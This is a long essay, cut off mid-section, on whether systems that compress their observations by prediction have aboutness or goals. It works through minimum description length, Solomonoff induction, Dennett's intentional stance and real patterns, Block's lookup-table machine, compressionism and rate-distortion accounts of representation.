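# Predictive compression and intentionality: whether a system that compresses its observations has goals

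## Compression, prediction, and two senses of intentionality

Predictive compression means storing observations in fewer bits by predicting them and recording only the information the predictions don't supply. In philosophy, intentionality means being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. Some accounts in philosophy and computer science hold that a system that compresses its observations well enough comes to represent the world, or even to want things. Others hold that a system has goals when an observer can describe its behavior more briefly by crediting it with goals.

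Suppose a program reads a town's daily rain record, in which each rainy day is a 1 and each dry day is a 0. Before each new entry, the program outputs a probability that the day will be dry. Then it reads the entry and adjusts. Nine days in ten are dry in this town, and after a few years the output stays close to 0.9. Is that number, as the program stores it, about the weather? And does the program want anything, such as an accurate forecast or a dry week?

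Many people would answer "perhaps" to the question about the weather and "obviously not" to the question about wanting. It is harder to explain why in terms that would also give sensible answers for a much larger predictor.

### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

A 1,000-day stretch of the record, with 900 dry days, takes 1,000 bits to write out plainly, one for each day. A shorter version has to use short codes for likely days and long codes for unlikely ones. An outcome to which the predictor gave probability p takes −log2 p bits, so a probability of one half takes 1 bit, a quarter takes 2, and an eighth takes 3. The code length of the record under that predictor is the total number of bits over all the days.

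| Probability given to "dry" | Bits per dry day | Bits per rainy day | Bits for 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 1.74 | 637 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 469 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 677 |

The predictor that matches the true rate gives the shortest record. Grünwald calls this general result the information inequality in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. If the data follow certain probabilities, the code built from those probabilities is the shortest on average. The figure 0.99 is closer to the true rate than 0.7 is, but its overconfidence produces a longer record, because each of the 100 rainy days then takes more than six bits.

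The average code length per day under the true probabilities, 0.469 bits here, is the entropy of the source. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code from which the data can be recovered exactly has a shorter average length. When a code is based on a predictor's wrong probabilities, its average length is the cross-entropy. For the predictor that gives 0.7, this is 0.637 bits a day, 0.168 bits more than the entropy.

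Arithmetic coding turns these code lengths into actual files. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and splits it in proportion to the prediction, so 0 to 0.9 stands for "dry" and the rest for "rain". It keeps the part that matches what happened and splits that part again. A dry day and then a rainy one leave the interval from 0.81 to 0.9. Its width, 0.09, is the probability that the predictor gave to those two days in that order. After 1,000 days the interval is about 2^−469 wide, so it takes about 469 binary digits to write a number inside it. That number is the compressed file. A decoder that runs the same predictor can retrace the splits and recover every day's weather. With exact arithmetic, the overhead for the whole record is less than two bits, according to the formula in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023).

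The same paper also applies the equivalence in reverse, turning a compressor into a predictor. This works for any compressor, whether or not its designers had prediction in mind. The compressor encodes the record so far, then encodes it again with one more symbol on the end. If the symbol adds k bits, it is given probability 2^−k. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, an everyday file compressor, and used it to fill in the missing halves of photographs. The results were noisy, and they point out that a good compression rate is no strong guarantee of good samples.

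Language models do to text what the rain program does to weather records. Their basic training minimises the sum of −log2 p over successive tokens (words or pieces of words), where p is the probability the model gave to each token. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) uses the same sum to approximate the size of the file that arithmetic coding produces from the model's probabilities. Language models can also compress unfamiliar kinds of data. Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mostly on text, on patches of photographs and on recorded speech. It shrank the photographs to less than half their original size and the speech to less than a quarter. PNG, an image format, shrank the photographs to 58.5 per cent of their original size, and FLAC, an audio format, shrank the speech to 30.3 per cent.

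### Counting the model as well

This assumes that the decoder already has the predictor, or model. If it doesn't, the sender must transmit the model too, and the description length is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to encode the data using it. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, statisticians should prefer the model that makes this total smallest.

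The model for the rain record is a single number, the count of dry days. It can take 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000, so stating it takes about 10 bits and brings the description length to about 479 bits. Rain might instead come in spells, with the overall rate still one day in ten but half of all rainy days followed by another. A model with two numbers, one for days after rain and one for days after a dry day, then takes about 20 bits to state and reduces the data to about 379 bits. The total falls to roughly 400 bits, so the second number is worth including. If the days are in fact independent, the second number still adds 10 bits but shortens the data by almost nothing, and the simpler model gives the shorter description.

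A program that learns as it goes doesn't need to send the model, because the decoder can repeat the same learning from the days it has already recovered. Laplace's rule, for example, estimates the chance of a dry day as the number of dry days so far plus one, divided by the number of days so far plus two. On the 1,000-day record it needs about 474 bits, only five more than a predictor given the rate from the start. The additions are needed because, as Grünwald shows, a learner that used the bare frequencies would put the chance of rain at zero after two dry days, and the first wet day would then take infinitely many bits to encode.

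A large model's parameters can take up far more space than the data it compresses. Chinchilla compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of its size, but its parameters take up 140 gigabytes. When Delétang and colleagues include the parameters, they report a "compressed" file 140 times the size of the original. With the parameters included, the model could save space only on a much larger body of data. Similarly, anyone who claims that attributing goals to a system shortens the description of its behaviour should count the bits needed to state those goals.

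### The shortest program

So far the models have come from a small family, with one or two probabilities each. The most general family is the set of all computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. In one of Grünwald's examples, a one-line loop prints ten thousand digits that repeat 0001. In another, the sequence is ten thousand coin tosses, and the shortest program is almost certainly not much shorter than one that quotes them in full, because no method fixed in advance can shorten more than one in a million such sequences by over 20 bits.

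Ray Solomonoff, working in the 1960s, turned this idea into a way of predicting. His predictor averages over every program that makes predictions and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so that each extra bit halves the weight. If q(x) is the probability that program q gave to the data x, the mixture gives

S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) · q(x).

The sum is at least as large as each of its terms, so the mixture's code for the data is longer than any given program's code by at most the length of the program itself. If a program that outputs 0.9 every day takes 60 bits to write, the mixture needs at most 529 bits for the rain record, and the excess over that program's code stays at or below 60 bits however long the record grows.

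No algorithm can find the shortest program for every sequence. The Solomonoff mixture is also uncomputable, although *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes that computable functions can approach it ever more closely.

The other problem is that "short" depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the data, but the constant may be large. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes a contrived language in which a run of zeros that later turns into ones is simpler than a run of zeros that never ends. Someone who measured length in that language would expect rain after a string of dry days. Defenders answer that predictors based on different languages converge as data accumulate. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal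 Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) concede that for any continuation of a short sequence, some language favours it, and they suggest lengthening the sequence by putting everything already known in front of it. That answer is reasonable for a science with centuries of data, but less reassuring when the data are an afternoon's observations of one animal or machine and the dispute is over whether "it wants food" counts as a short description.

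### Aboutness, goals and intentions

"Intentionality" in philosophy has little to do with intending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, to represent them or to stand for them. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives "aboutness" as the nearest synonym, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes its connection with the ordinary idea of an intention as only peripheral. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of a person who believes that today is rainy. That belief is about today's weather and involves no purpose.

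The rain program's code length cannot show whether its 0.9 has this property. If a factory's log of defective bolts happened to be the same string of digits, the program would pass through the same states and save the same number of bits, but nobody would call those states forecasts of rain. Whatever connects the number to the weather must include something besides the compression, perhaps the rain gauge that produced the record or the use that people make of the output.

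Desires are about things too, so aboutness alone does not separate believing from wanting. Philosophers distinguish the two by direction of fit. If a gardener believes that tomorrow will be dry and it rains, she has made a mistake and her belief ought to change. If she only *wants* tomorrow to be dry, rain means that the world doesn't match her desire, not that she has made a mistake. The 0.9 behaves like the belief, because when rain becomes more common, the program moves the number towards the record and does nothing to move the rain towards the number. A system with some power over the weather or the rain gauge would be a less clear case, because it could also reduce the mismatch by changing what it observes.

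A goal, in the least demanding sense, is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about. A gardener whose goal is for her seedlings to survive waters them when the soil is dry, covers them when a storm is coming, and borrows a hose when her own splits. Human agents usually have goals in a fuller sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who has commonly adopted the goal after weighing the options and is aware of aiming at it. A system might have a goal in the first sense without any deliberation or awareness.

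An intention requires more than a desire. The gardener could want her seedlings to live all week and never decide to do anything about it. Once she decides on Sunday to water them on Wednesday evening, she turns down invitations for Wednesday, works out where to find a watering can, and does not reconsider the decision each morning. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions in this way, as elements of partial plans that feed into further reasoning and coordinate a person's activities over time.

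*The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013), however, argues that an intention is nothing more than a desire paired with a belief. If this is right, a system that has beliefs and wants something is already close to intending it. A goal in the thin sense would still not be enough for intention, because a system's behaviour can tend towards an outcome without the system having any beliefs about how to reach it.

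### Compression inside the system and compression by an observer

The rain program compresses the weather record. Someone studying the program might separately look for a compact account of what it does. In *Compressionism*, Maguire, Mulhall and colleagues describe both kinds of compression. They argue that a brain compresses sensory input, and that the more it compresses, the better it can be said to understand. People also compress one another's behaviour. An observer posits a concise "self" that motivates a neighbour's actions, and predicts from that instead of memorising every action.

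Their topic, intelligence and consciousness, is slightly different from this report's, but the rain program makes the two kinds of compression easy to distinguish. The program removes more than half the bits from its record using only a running count, which involves very little that anyone would call understanding. An observer can already predict each of its outputs exactly with Laplace's rule, so adding that the program wants to be accurate doesn't shorten the observer's description.

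The main views on whether predictors have goals differ over whether the compression that matters is an observer's compression of the system's behaviour or the system's compression of its own observations, and over whether either is enough. Daniel Dennett holds that goals are patterns in behaviour, which an observer picks up by taking the intentional stance, treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A second view holds that the pressure to compress observations produces states inside the system that represent the world. Its defenders sometimes develop this idea with rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how much accuracy a limited number of bits can preserve. Some theorists of the brain go further and hold that minimising prediction error is itself a form of wanting, at least in a creature that can act to make its predictions come true. A fourth view, opposed to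 this, is that a pure predictor, a system trained only to predict data and whose outputs are not selected for their effects, has no goals of its own. A fifth view, which concerns language models in particular, is that the goals belong to the characters whose words the model predicts.

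## The view that goals are patterns in behaviour

A person playing chess against a computer could predict its next move by tracing the currents in its circuits, or by following the instructions in its program. She could also assume that the computer knows where the pieces are and is trying to win, and predict that it will make the best move available. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, called these strategies the physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance. The best chess programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the instructions, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine much like a human player.

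Predictions from the physical stance need only the laws of nature and the state of the object. The design stance also assumes that the object works as designed, so anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Dennett (1981) remarks in *True Believers* that predicting the behaviour of a clock pumped full of liquid helium requires the physical stance again. The intentional stance adds the assumption that the system does what is rational, given its information and goals. A chess program that plays endgames badly will sometimes violate this assumption, and the prediction will fail even though the machine is in perfect working order.

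*True Believers* also sets out the procedure. The observer treats the object as a rational agent and works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. These are mostly truths that matter to the object and that its experience has made available to it. She then works out its desires in the same way, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. She starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward, since nobody is perfectly rational.

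An example from 1971 shows why someone might call what this method finds a goal. A mouse has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose to get food. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner wanted laws that linked stimuli directly to bodily movements. If such a law held here and someone moved the bar an inch further away, the mouse would still take four steps and jab its nose into empty air. An observer who thinks the mouse wants food and expects the bar to deliver it will predict a fifth step. This is a thought experiment, but few people would expect the mouse to stop at four steps. The goal description also covers a detour around an obstacle without getting longer, whereas a list of movements would need a new entry for each change in the box.

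### Finding a pattern in noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, expressed this kind of saving in bits. He printed six frames of 900 dots each, all made by one program. The program laid down ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white to make five black squares, then added random noise in amounts that varied between frames. One frame is almost perfect. The squares are still visible in the two frames with 25 per cent noise, but the last frame looks like pure static.

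Dennett tests whether a frame contains a pattern by counting the bits needed to send the frame to someone else. The bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn, always takes 900 bits. A pattern exists in the data if some description is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For the almost perfect frame, the sender can use fewer bits by stating the rule and listing the exceptions. The last frame has so many exceptions that stating the rule saves nothing, so by this test the frame does not contain the pattern, regardless of how it was produced.

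The test requires only that *some* shorter description exist, but whether a particular description is short enough can depend on the code. Picking out one dot among 900 takes nearly ten bits, so a list of exceptions soon grows longer than the bit map. A code of the kind used for the rain record gives a shorter description by assigning each dot's expected colour a probability that matches the noise level. In the figures below, noise is the share of dots with the wrong colour. The figures exclude the bits needed to state the rule and the noise level.

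| Dots with the wrong colour | Bits to list the exceptions | Bits with matching probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | 73 |
| 10% | 883 | 422 |
| 25% | 2,208 | 730 |
| 50% | 4,416 | 900 |

At 25 per cent noise, the better code leaves 170 bits for stating the rule and the noise level, which should be more than enough, but at 50 per cent noise it leaves no bits for them.

Two people can also find different patterns in the same dots. In Dennett's example, Jones sees a simple pattern with a lot of noise. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, and uses a more complicated rule that is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Each bets on the next dot, allowing for his own error rate when he looks for odds, and both get rich. Brown says that his pattern is the more real one. Jones replies that his own takes much less work and lets him place more bets. Dennett sees no need to choose between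 them, since whether a simpler rule is worth the extra errors depends on the purpose.

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, argues that how far a rule shortens the data is a mathematical fact, but which rule is best to use depends on the user's aims and limits. In his toy example, a two-digit rule for a 16-digit string gets ten digits wrong, and an eight-digit rule gets two wrong. If each digit and each error counts as one bit, the totals are 12 and 10 bits, compared with 16 for writing the string out. The eight-digit rule is therefore better under the minimum description length principle. By Dennett's test, both rules describe real patterns, because both totals are below 16.

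### From dots to chess players

Bars of dots don't do anything, so to get closer to behaviour, Dennett turned to John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either on or off. At every tick, a cell keeps its state if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule to every cell can predict the grid perfectly.

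Some groups of cells hold together, however. The glider, a shape made of five cells, travels diagonally across the grid, and a shape called an eater can destroy it in four ticks. An observer who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict the behaviour of large arrangements without computing each cell. She runs a small risk of error, because stray debris sometimes breaks the shapes.

In principle, such shapes can be the parts of a general-purpose computer. Dennett quotes an estimate that one that also reproduces itself would need about 10^13 cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across at a millimetre per cell. This computer could run a chess program, and an observer who realised that it was playing chess could predict its future by looking for good moves instead of computing trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. She can see the whole grid, and its one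 rule has no exceptions, so she already has the facts she needs to predict every cell. Thinking in terms of moves and checkmate lets her make most of the same predictions with far less computation.

### Mild realism

Dennett says the same of people. We can predict that someone will duck when a brick flies at her head, although nobody could trace the light from the brick to her eye and the signals from her eye to her muscles. In *True Believers* he concludes that believing something is no more than being a system whose behaviour is best predicted by an interpretation that includes that belief. The same interpretation includes the system's desires and goals. This goes further than his 1971 definition, under which an intentional system was only one whose behaviour could be predicted by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. That definition did not address whether the system really had them.

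The view is a kind of realism because, although observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, whether it works is an objective matter. Dennett contrasts the stance with astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere. He says nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others".

Dennett's realism about beliefs and goals is mild because it does not require anything in the brain to match each one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the head, and that behaviour shows them through noise, as Dennett's first frames of dots show a clean printing rule. Dennett answered with a second set of frames. He started with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly gave small groups of neighbouring dots their majority colour, until fairly sharp bars appeared, although the process contained no rule for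 printing sharp bars. Dennett thought some loose version of Fodor's hypothesis would probably turn out to be true, but that this would be a separate discovery about brains, which the success of everyday psychology doesn't guarantee.

Mild realism also allows that in some cases there is no fact about what a person wants. In another of Dennett's examples, Brown and Jones interpret a woman named Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires are alike in outline but differ in detail, and they sometimes make different predictions, such as whether she will order steak or lobster, or whether she will take her own life. Each is right on some occasions and wrong on others, and neither can find anything in his failures that would improve his account. Dennett holds that in such a case nothing deeper need settle what Ella really wants. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations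 to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, but switching scales never changes a prediction, while switching between Brown's and Jones's accounts sometimes does. Theorems covered later formalise a related problem, the inference of goals from behaviour.

### What this implies for the rain program

The rain program shortens its weather record by more than half, so by Dennett's test there is a real pattern in the weather. That pattern does not give the clouds or the program a goal. The program would have a goal only if describing it as having beliefs and desires made its outputs easier to predict, but Laplace's rule already predicts them exactly.

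Dennett considers a similar case in *True Believers*. A lecturer could say that his lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. If the lectern is rational, this belief and desire predict that it will stay put. But everyone already knew that it would, so attributing them to the lectern adds no predictive power.

The rain program is a slightly better candidate than the lectern. Someone who had never heard of Laplace's rule could predict its output by asking what a careful forecaster would say after years of mostly dry days, and would guess a number near 0.9. Dennett accepts a thermostat as the most meagre sort of intentional system, so he might accept the program on the same terms. The reason would be that treating the program as a forecaster saves the observer effort, not that the program compresses its own observations. A chess machine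 would be a much stronger candidate even if it stored its games in the most wasteful format, while gzip compresses files but gives observers no reason to attribute desires to it.

Dennett's discussion of the thermostat also bears on whether the 0.9 is about the weather. The same thermostat, attached to different equipment, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are barely about temperature. The rain program could likewise process a log of defective bolts. Dennett imagines giving the thermostat an eye to spot shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel. With each addition, the device would suit fewer other jobs, and its internal states would have a more definite subject. By that reasoning, better compression of a single column of digits would do little to make the rain program's states about the weather, but more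 ways of observing and acting on the weather would help a great deal.

### An observer who doesn't need the stance

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection involving Martians much cleverer than us, who can predict everything on Wall Street from the motions of particles. To them, we would be as simple as thermostats are to engineers. If a system has beliefs and goals only because an observer needs the intentional stance to predict it, then we would have beliefs and goals relative to other humans but not relative to the Martians.

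Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict each movement of his fingers and vocal cords. Many other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see what all these movements have in common, they miss a real pattern.

He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both listen as Mrs Gardner answers the phone and learns that the caller will be home within the hour with his boss. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts this too, but only after calculating details such as how the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

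The stockbroker example is a better argument than the prediction contest, because the contest works just as well when the thing being predicted has no mind. Critics point out that a Martian who could only calculate forward from one instant to the next would be just as amazed by someone who glanced at a rugged slope, saw nothing that would stop a rolling rock, and predicted that the rock would cross a line halfway down. That person knows where the rock will end up and infers what must happen on the way. The Martian can't reason like this, but nobody would conclude that the rock has a goal he failed to notice.

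The same critics argue that Dennett's account is circular because it defines the intentional stance in terms of belief and desire, then explains belief by the success of the stance. They propose starting with a system described in purely physical terms and an observer who knows all the physics and can fill in what happens between a beginning and an end. If even this observer has to credit the system with something like beliefs and goals to predict it, the attribution is a result of the analysis. This is a harder and more informative test than Dennett's because it requires us to identify which physical features make talk of goals useful.

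Another objection accepts that the short description works but denies that this matters. Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, develops it on behalf of Paul Churchland, who expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs and desires. Describing every particle introduces no noise, and a theorist who wants a complete account of the world may not care how long it takes. Champagne answers that no science works like this. Astronomers use Newton's laws, which compress the positions of the planets and leave out a great deal of detail. If leaving out detail disqualified an explanation, it would disqualify explanations in the other sciences as well as in psychology.

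*Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) discusses tiny nickel spheres floating on water in an alternating magnetic field. The spheres assemble into snake-like chains that swim and pick up loose spheres, and observers readily describe them as hungry. According to beim Graben, mechanics, electrodynamics and fluid dynamics explain these swimmers completely. He concludes that fitting the intentional stance is necessary for being a true believer but not sufficient, whereas Dennett holds that a true believer is simply a system whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts. The swimmers don't refute Dennett, because observers can find "hungry" a natural word without being able to predict the swimmers' paths with it. They do show how easily people attribute goals to a system before anyone has measured how much this simplifies prediction.

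### Ross's additional conditions

A pattern can, by chance, compress data already collected. Ten tosses of a fair coin alternate perfectly between heads and tails about once in 500 tries, and "alternating" then describes those tosses briefly but doesn't help predict the eleventh. The philosopher Don Ross therefore requires a pattern to be projectible, meaning that it must support predictions about new cases from at least one physically possible point of view. According to Champagne's report of Ross's conditions, the pattern must also give a more efficient encoding than the bit map, and there must be some aspect of the system that an observer at some such point of view can't track without that encoding.

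The tracking requirement turns Dennett's stockbroker argument into a condition that every pattern must meet. The broker's order meets it, because a list of finger movements doesn't group together the different ways of buying the same shares. The rain program's supposed wish to be accurate doesn't meet it, because Laplace's rule tracks everything that the wish does. Dennett's own criterion, taken alone, is easier to meet, because the intentional description only has to improve on the bit map and isn't compared with the best alternative. Formal tests of goal-directedness, which a later section covers, make that comparison explicitly.

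### A machine that looks up its answers

On Dennett's account, whether a system has goals does not depend directly on how it produces its behaviour. Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that any account of intelligence must consider how behaviour is produced. He claims that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, and still differ in intelligence because they process information differently.

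His example is a machine that stores every possible conversation of a fixed length in which one party's replies all make sense. After each remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and gives the next reply in it. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* describes a version with a body, in which a computer replaces someone's brain and runs an enormous set of spreadsheets. The computer looks up the present state of the senses in one column, sends the body the command in the next, and opens the sheet named in the third. The body behaves just as it did before, and would do so in any situation.

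An observer can predict either machine from the intentional stance as well as she can predict a person, so by Dennett's definition both machines have beliefs and goals. *True Believers*, published in the same year as Block's paper, contains material for a reply. As designers add abilities to a system, its internal complexity tends to grow explosively, and a brain that is finite, compact and fast must have some efficient way to avoid this. A table has no such method, so if a judge could choose among 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, it would have to cover 10^60 conversations, more than there are atoms in the Earth. Any real system that behaves like a person must therefore be organised very differently inside from a table.

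That is persuasive about actual machines, but it doesn't answer Block's claim, which is about what intelligence is. If the table would lack intelligence were it to exist, then intelligence depends on more than behaviour. Pelczar instead accepts that the right relation between inputs and outputs is enough for cognition, but he places those inputs and outputs at the surface of the brain rather than in the movements of the body.

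The example is more damaging to an account of belief or intelligence than to an account of goals in the least demanding sense. A body run by spreadsheets would still water the seedlings, and would borrow a hose if its own split. Its behaviour would be organised to keep the seedlings alive, even if it involved no thought about them.

### Models that predict the same behaviour

Two computer programs can sort lists by different methods and always return the same results. An observer who sees only the input and output lists could write a model of each method, and the two models might be equally accurate and equally short. She then cannot tell from their accuracy and length which method the machine uses. Data on running time might distinguish the methods, but Dennett gives no rule for deciding when the data are rich enough to show that the parts of a model are real. The same problem arises for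 minds when two accounts of someone's beliefs and goals predict the same actions using the same number of bits.

Dennett can answer that if Ella's behaviour doesn't settle what her goals are, there is no further fact that would. This is much less convincing for the sorting machine, because an engineer can open it and read the program. One proposed remedy adds a test of how easily an observer can map the machine's physical states onto the states in the model. On this test, the machine instantiates the model if a short program can do the translation faithfully, but not if the translation has to be nearly as complicated as the machine's whole history.

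This remedy would probably deal with Block's table as well. An arbitrary row of the table may contain nothing that corresponds to a belief about hoses, so a program that translated rows into beliefs would have to be very long. But the remedy gives up part of what made Dennett's view attractive, because an observer could no longer establish from behaviour alone that a system has a goal.

### The choice of description language

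Every comparison so far has assumed a language in which to count the bits. If any language were allowed, the test for real patterns would be trivial, because someone could always invent a code that gives a chosen frame a one-letter name. Dennett addresses this in a footnote by requiring the code to be part of a general system that can describe every frame. A system that names all possible 900-dot frames needs names of up to 900 bits, and giving one frame a shorter name means giving others longer ones.

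Requiring a general language prevents the crudest cheating but leaves more than one language to choose from. "It wants food" is a short description for human observers partly because they already have words for wanting and believing. A Martian whose language had only physical terms would need a long definition of wanting before he could use the idea. Gładziejewski states the test in terms of one fixed programming language, so the answer is definite once someone has chosen that language.

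The choice of language matters less when data are plentiful. Suppose that crediting an animal with a desire for food saves half a bit on each of its observed choices. If stating the desire takes 5 bits, the savings offset this after 10 choices. In a language where stating it takes 200 bits, they do so after 400. Two observers of a mouse, one using each language, could both record 400 choices in a few days. With only 50 recorded, they could agree about everything the mouse had done and about every law of physics, and still disagree about whether it had a goal.

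## The view that compressing observations produces representation

The mouse in the box must compress its own observations, because its senses deliver far more information than it could store or use. Its brain has to keep some of that information and drop the rest. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that aboutness comes from this need to compress. On their view, a system that compresses its observations well enough has states that stand for things in the world, whether or not an observer finds it useful to say so.

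### Compression as understanding

Maguire and colleagues proposed the name "compressionism" in 2015 for the strongest form of the idea, the view that data compression supports both intelligence and consciousness. One of their examples is the sequence 4, 6, 8, 12, 14, 18, 20, 24. Someone who notices that each number is an odd prime plus one can state the sequence briefly and continue it. Maguire and colleagues think she can also claim to understand it, because such a short rule is probably the one that produced the numbers. They say the same of pictures. A program that treats a drawing of a house as a grid of pixels has to record every pixel. A person recognises the house, so if one pixel in the roof is damaged, she knows what colour it should be.

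For text, Maguire and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Shannon asked people to guess hidden letters one at a time. The guesses implied that English carries about 1 bit per character. Maguire and colleagues held that a program could match this only by finding the same deep patterns that people use, which relate to real structures and concepts. Language models have since done better. Chinchilla compressed a Wikipedia file to 8.3 per cent of its original size, or about 0.66 bits per character, not counting the model's parameters. The comparison is rough, since the file contains repetitive markup and Chinchilla had probably seen much of the text in training. Still, anyone who accepts compression as a test of understanding now has to say either that such models understand text or that the test was too easy.

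Maguire and colleagues base their account of consciousness on how compressed files behave. If the first bit of an uncompressed text is damaged, the other bits remain readable. In an ideally compressed file, every bit depends on all the others, so the same damage can ruin the whole file, and no particular set of bits holds the first word. Maguire and colleagues think that people's behaviour is hard to break into independent parts in much the same way. They treat consciousness as a heuristic that observers adopt, attributing it to a system when its compression is so sophisticated that they are forced to model the system as a unit. Their theory therefore relies on an observer's choice of model, as Dennett's does, even though it starts with compression inside the system.

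Dependence between bits is a weak basis for this. An encryption scheme can make every bit of a file depend on every other bit without shortening the file. Maguire and colleagues also accept that ordinary image and video compressors aren't aware. They suggest that a brain, in addition to compressing, belongs to a body that engages with its surroundings, and that it compresses observations of its own behaviour. Both additions are sensible, but they mean that compression alone isn't enough. The theory also leaves open what a compressor's states are about, which is the problem illustrated by the rain program and the log of defective bolts.

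### What half a bit can store

So far the compression has been lossless, so a decoder could recover every day of the rain record. A brain lacks the capacity for that, so philosophers who want a more exact account of representation turn to rate-distortion theory, Shannon's mathematics of compression with errors. The rate is how many bits of information the code keeps about each observation. The distortion is a score for how badly the recovered version differs from the original. Shannon proved that each level of distortion has a minimum rate, written R(D), below which no code can achieve it.

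Martínez, in *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization*, illustrates this with a fair coin, where each wrongly recovered toss counts as one error. If D is the share of tosses that come out wrong, the minimum rate is

R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) = −D log2 D − (1 − D) log2(1 − D).

At D = 0.11, H(D) is 0.5, so half a bit per toss is enough for a record in which about 11 per cent of the tosses are wrong.

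Storing every second toss exactly and guessing the rest saves half the bits but gets a quarter of the tosses wrong. The better code treats a long run of tosses as a single item. For a run of 1,000, the coder and decoder share a list of roughly 2^500 sequences, chosen so that almost any run differs from one of them in only about 110 places. The coder sends that sequence's position in the list, which takes about 500 bits.

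| Bits per toss | Errors per 1,000 tosses, best possible code | Errors per 1,000 tosses, storing some exactly and guessing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.25 | 215 | 375 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 250 |
| 0.75 | 42 | 125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the best code for storing coin tosses, each extra quarter of a bit removes fewer errors than the one before. The decline is smooth, so no particular rate stands out as the right one.

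### Sweet spots

In other cases one rate does stand out, and Martínez (2018), in *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots*, argues that representations belong at that rate. His example is vervet monkeys, which biologists usually describe as having separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Three calls can't convey everything about an approaching predator, so the monkeys' code must lose information.

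Martínez's simplified model has two kinds of predator. Each has a main property, which is present half the time, and four others that copy the main one with 95 per cent reliability. The state of the world is a string of ten 0s and 1s, and the distortion is the share of them that the decoder gets wrong. The decoder gets half of them wrong with no bits and about 4 per cent wrong with two bits. Removing the remaining errors would take about 2.3 more bits. Martínez calls a point like this, after which extra bits become much less useful, a sweet spot.

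The best two-bit code uses a majority vote. If most of the five properties in the first group are present, the coder sets the first bit to 1, and the decoder fills in all five as present. The second bit does the same for the second group. It is natural to say the first bit represents a predator of the first kind, since the code treats many different patterns of evidence as signs of one thing. A coder that set each bit by checking only one property in its group would do worse, getting nearly 7 per cent of the properties wrong.

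Martínez therefore gives two conditions for a signal to be a representation. The rate-distortion curve must have a sweet spot, and the signal must belong to a coding scheme close to that spot. The coin fails the first condition, which fits the common view that a mechanism tracking a single cue does not need representations. The rain program fails for the same reason, since a record of wet and dry days behaves like a biased coin. A weather station that recorded pressure, wind, cloud and rain together might pass, because an approaching front changes all four.

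These verdicts are plausible, but Martínez doesn't say how sharp the bend has to be. His paper on categorisation describes a world of objects that fall into four clusters according to two measurable features, such as length and weight. The best code with four signals assigns each object to the nearest cluster, and the decoder returns the cluster's centre, much as someone who hears "bird" may picture a typical bird. The curve for this world bends only somewhat at two bits. If representation depends on such bends, it must come in degrees.

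The sweet spot also depends on what the animal does with the signal. If a monkey has one fixed response to a predator, and only one of the predator's properties affects whether that response succeeds, the distortion measure should count only errors about that property. The curve for the same predators then looks like the coin's again.

### The cost of the coders

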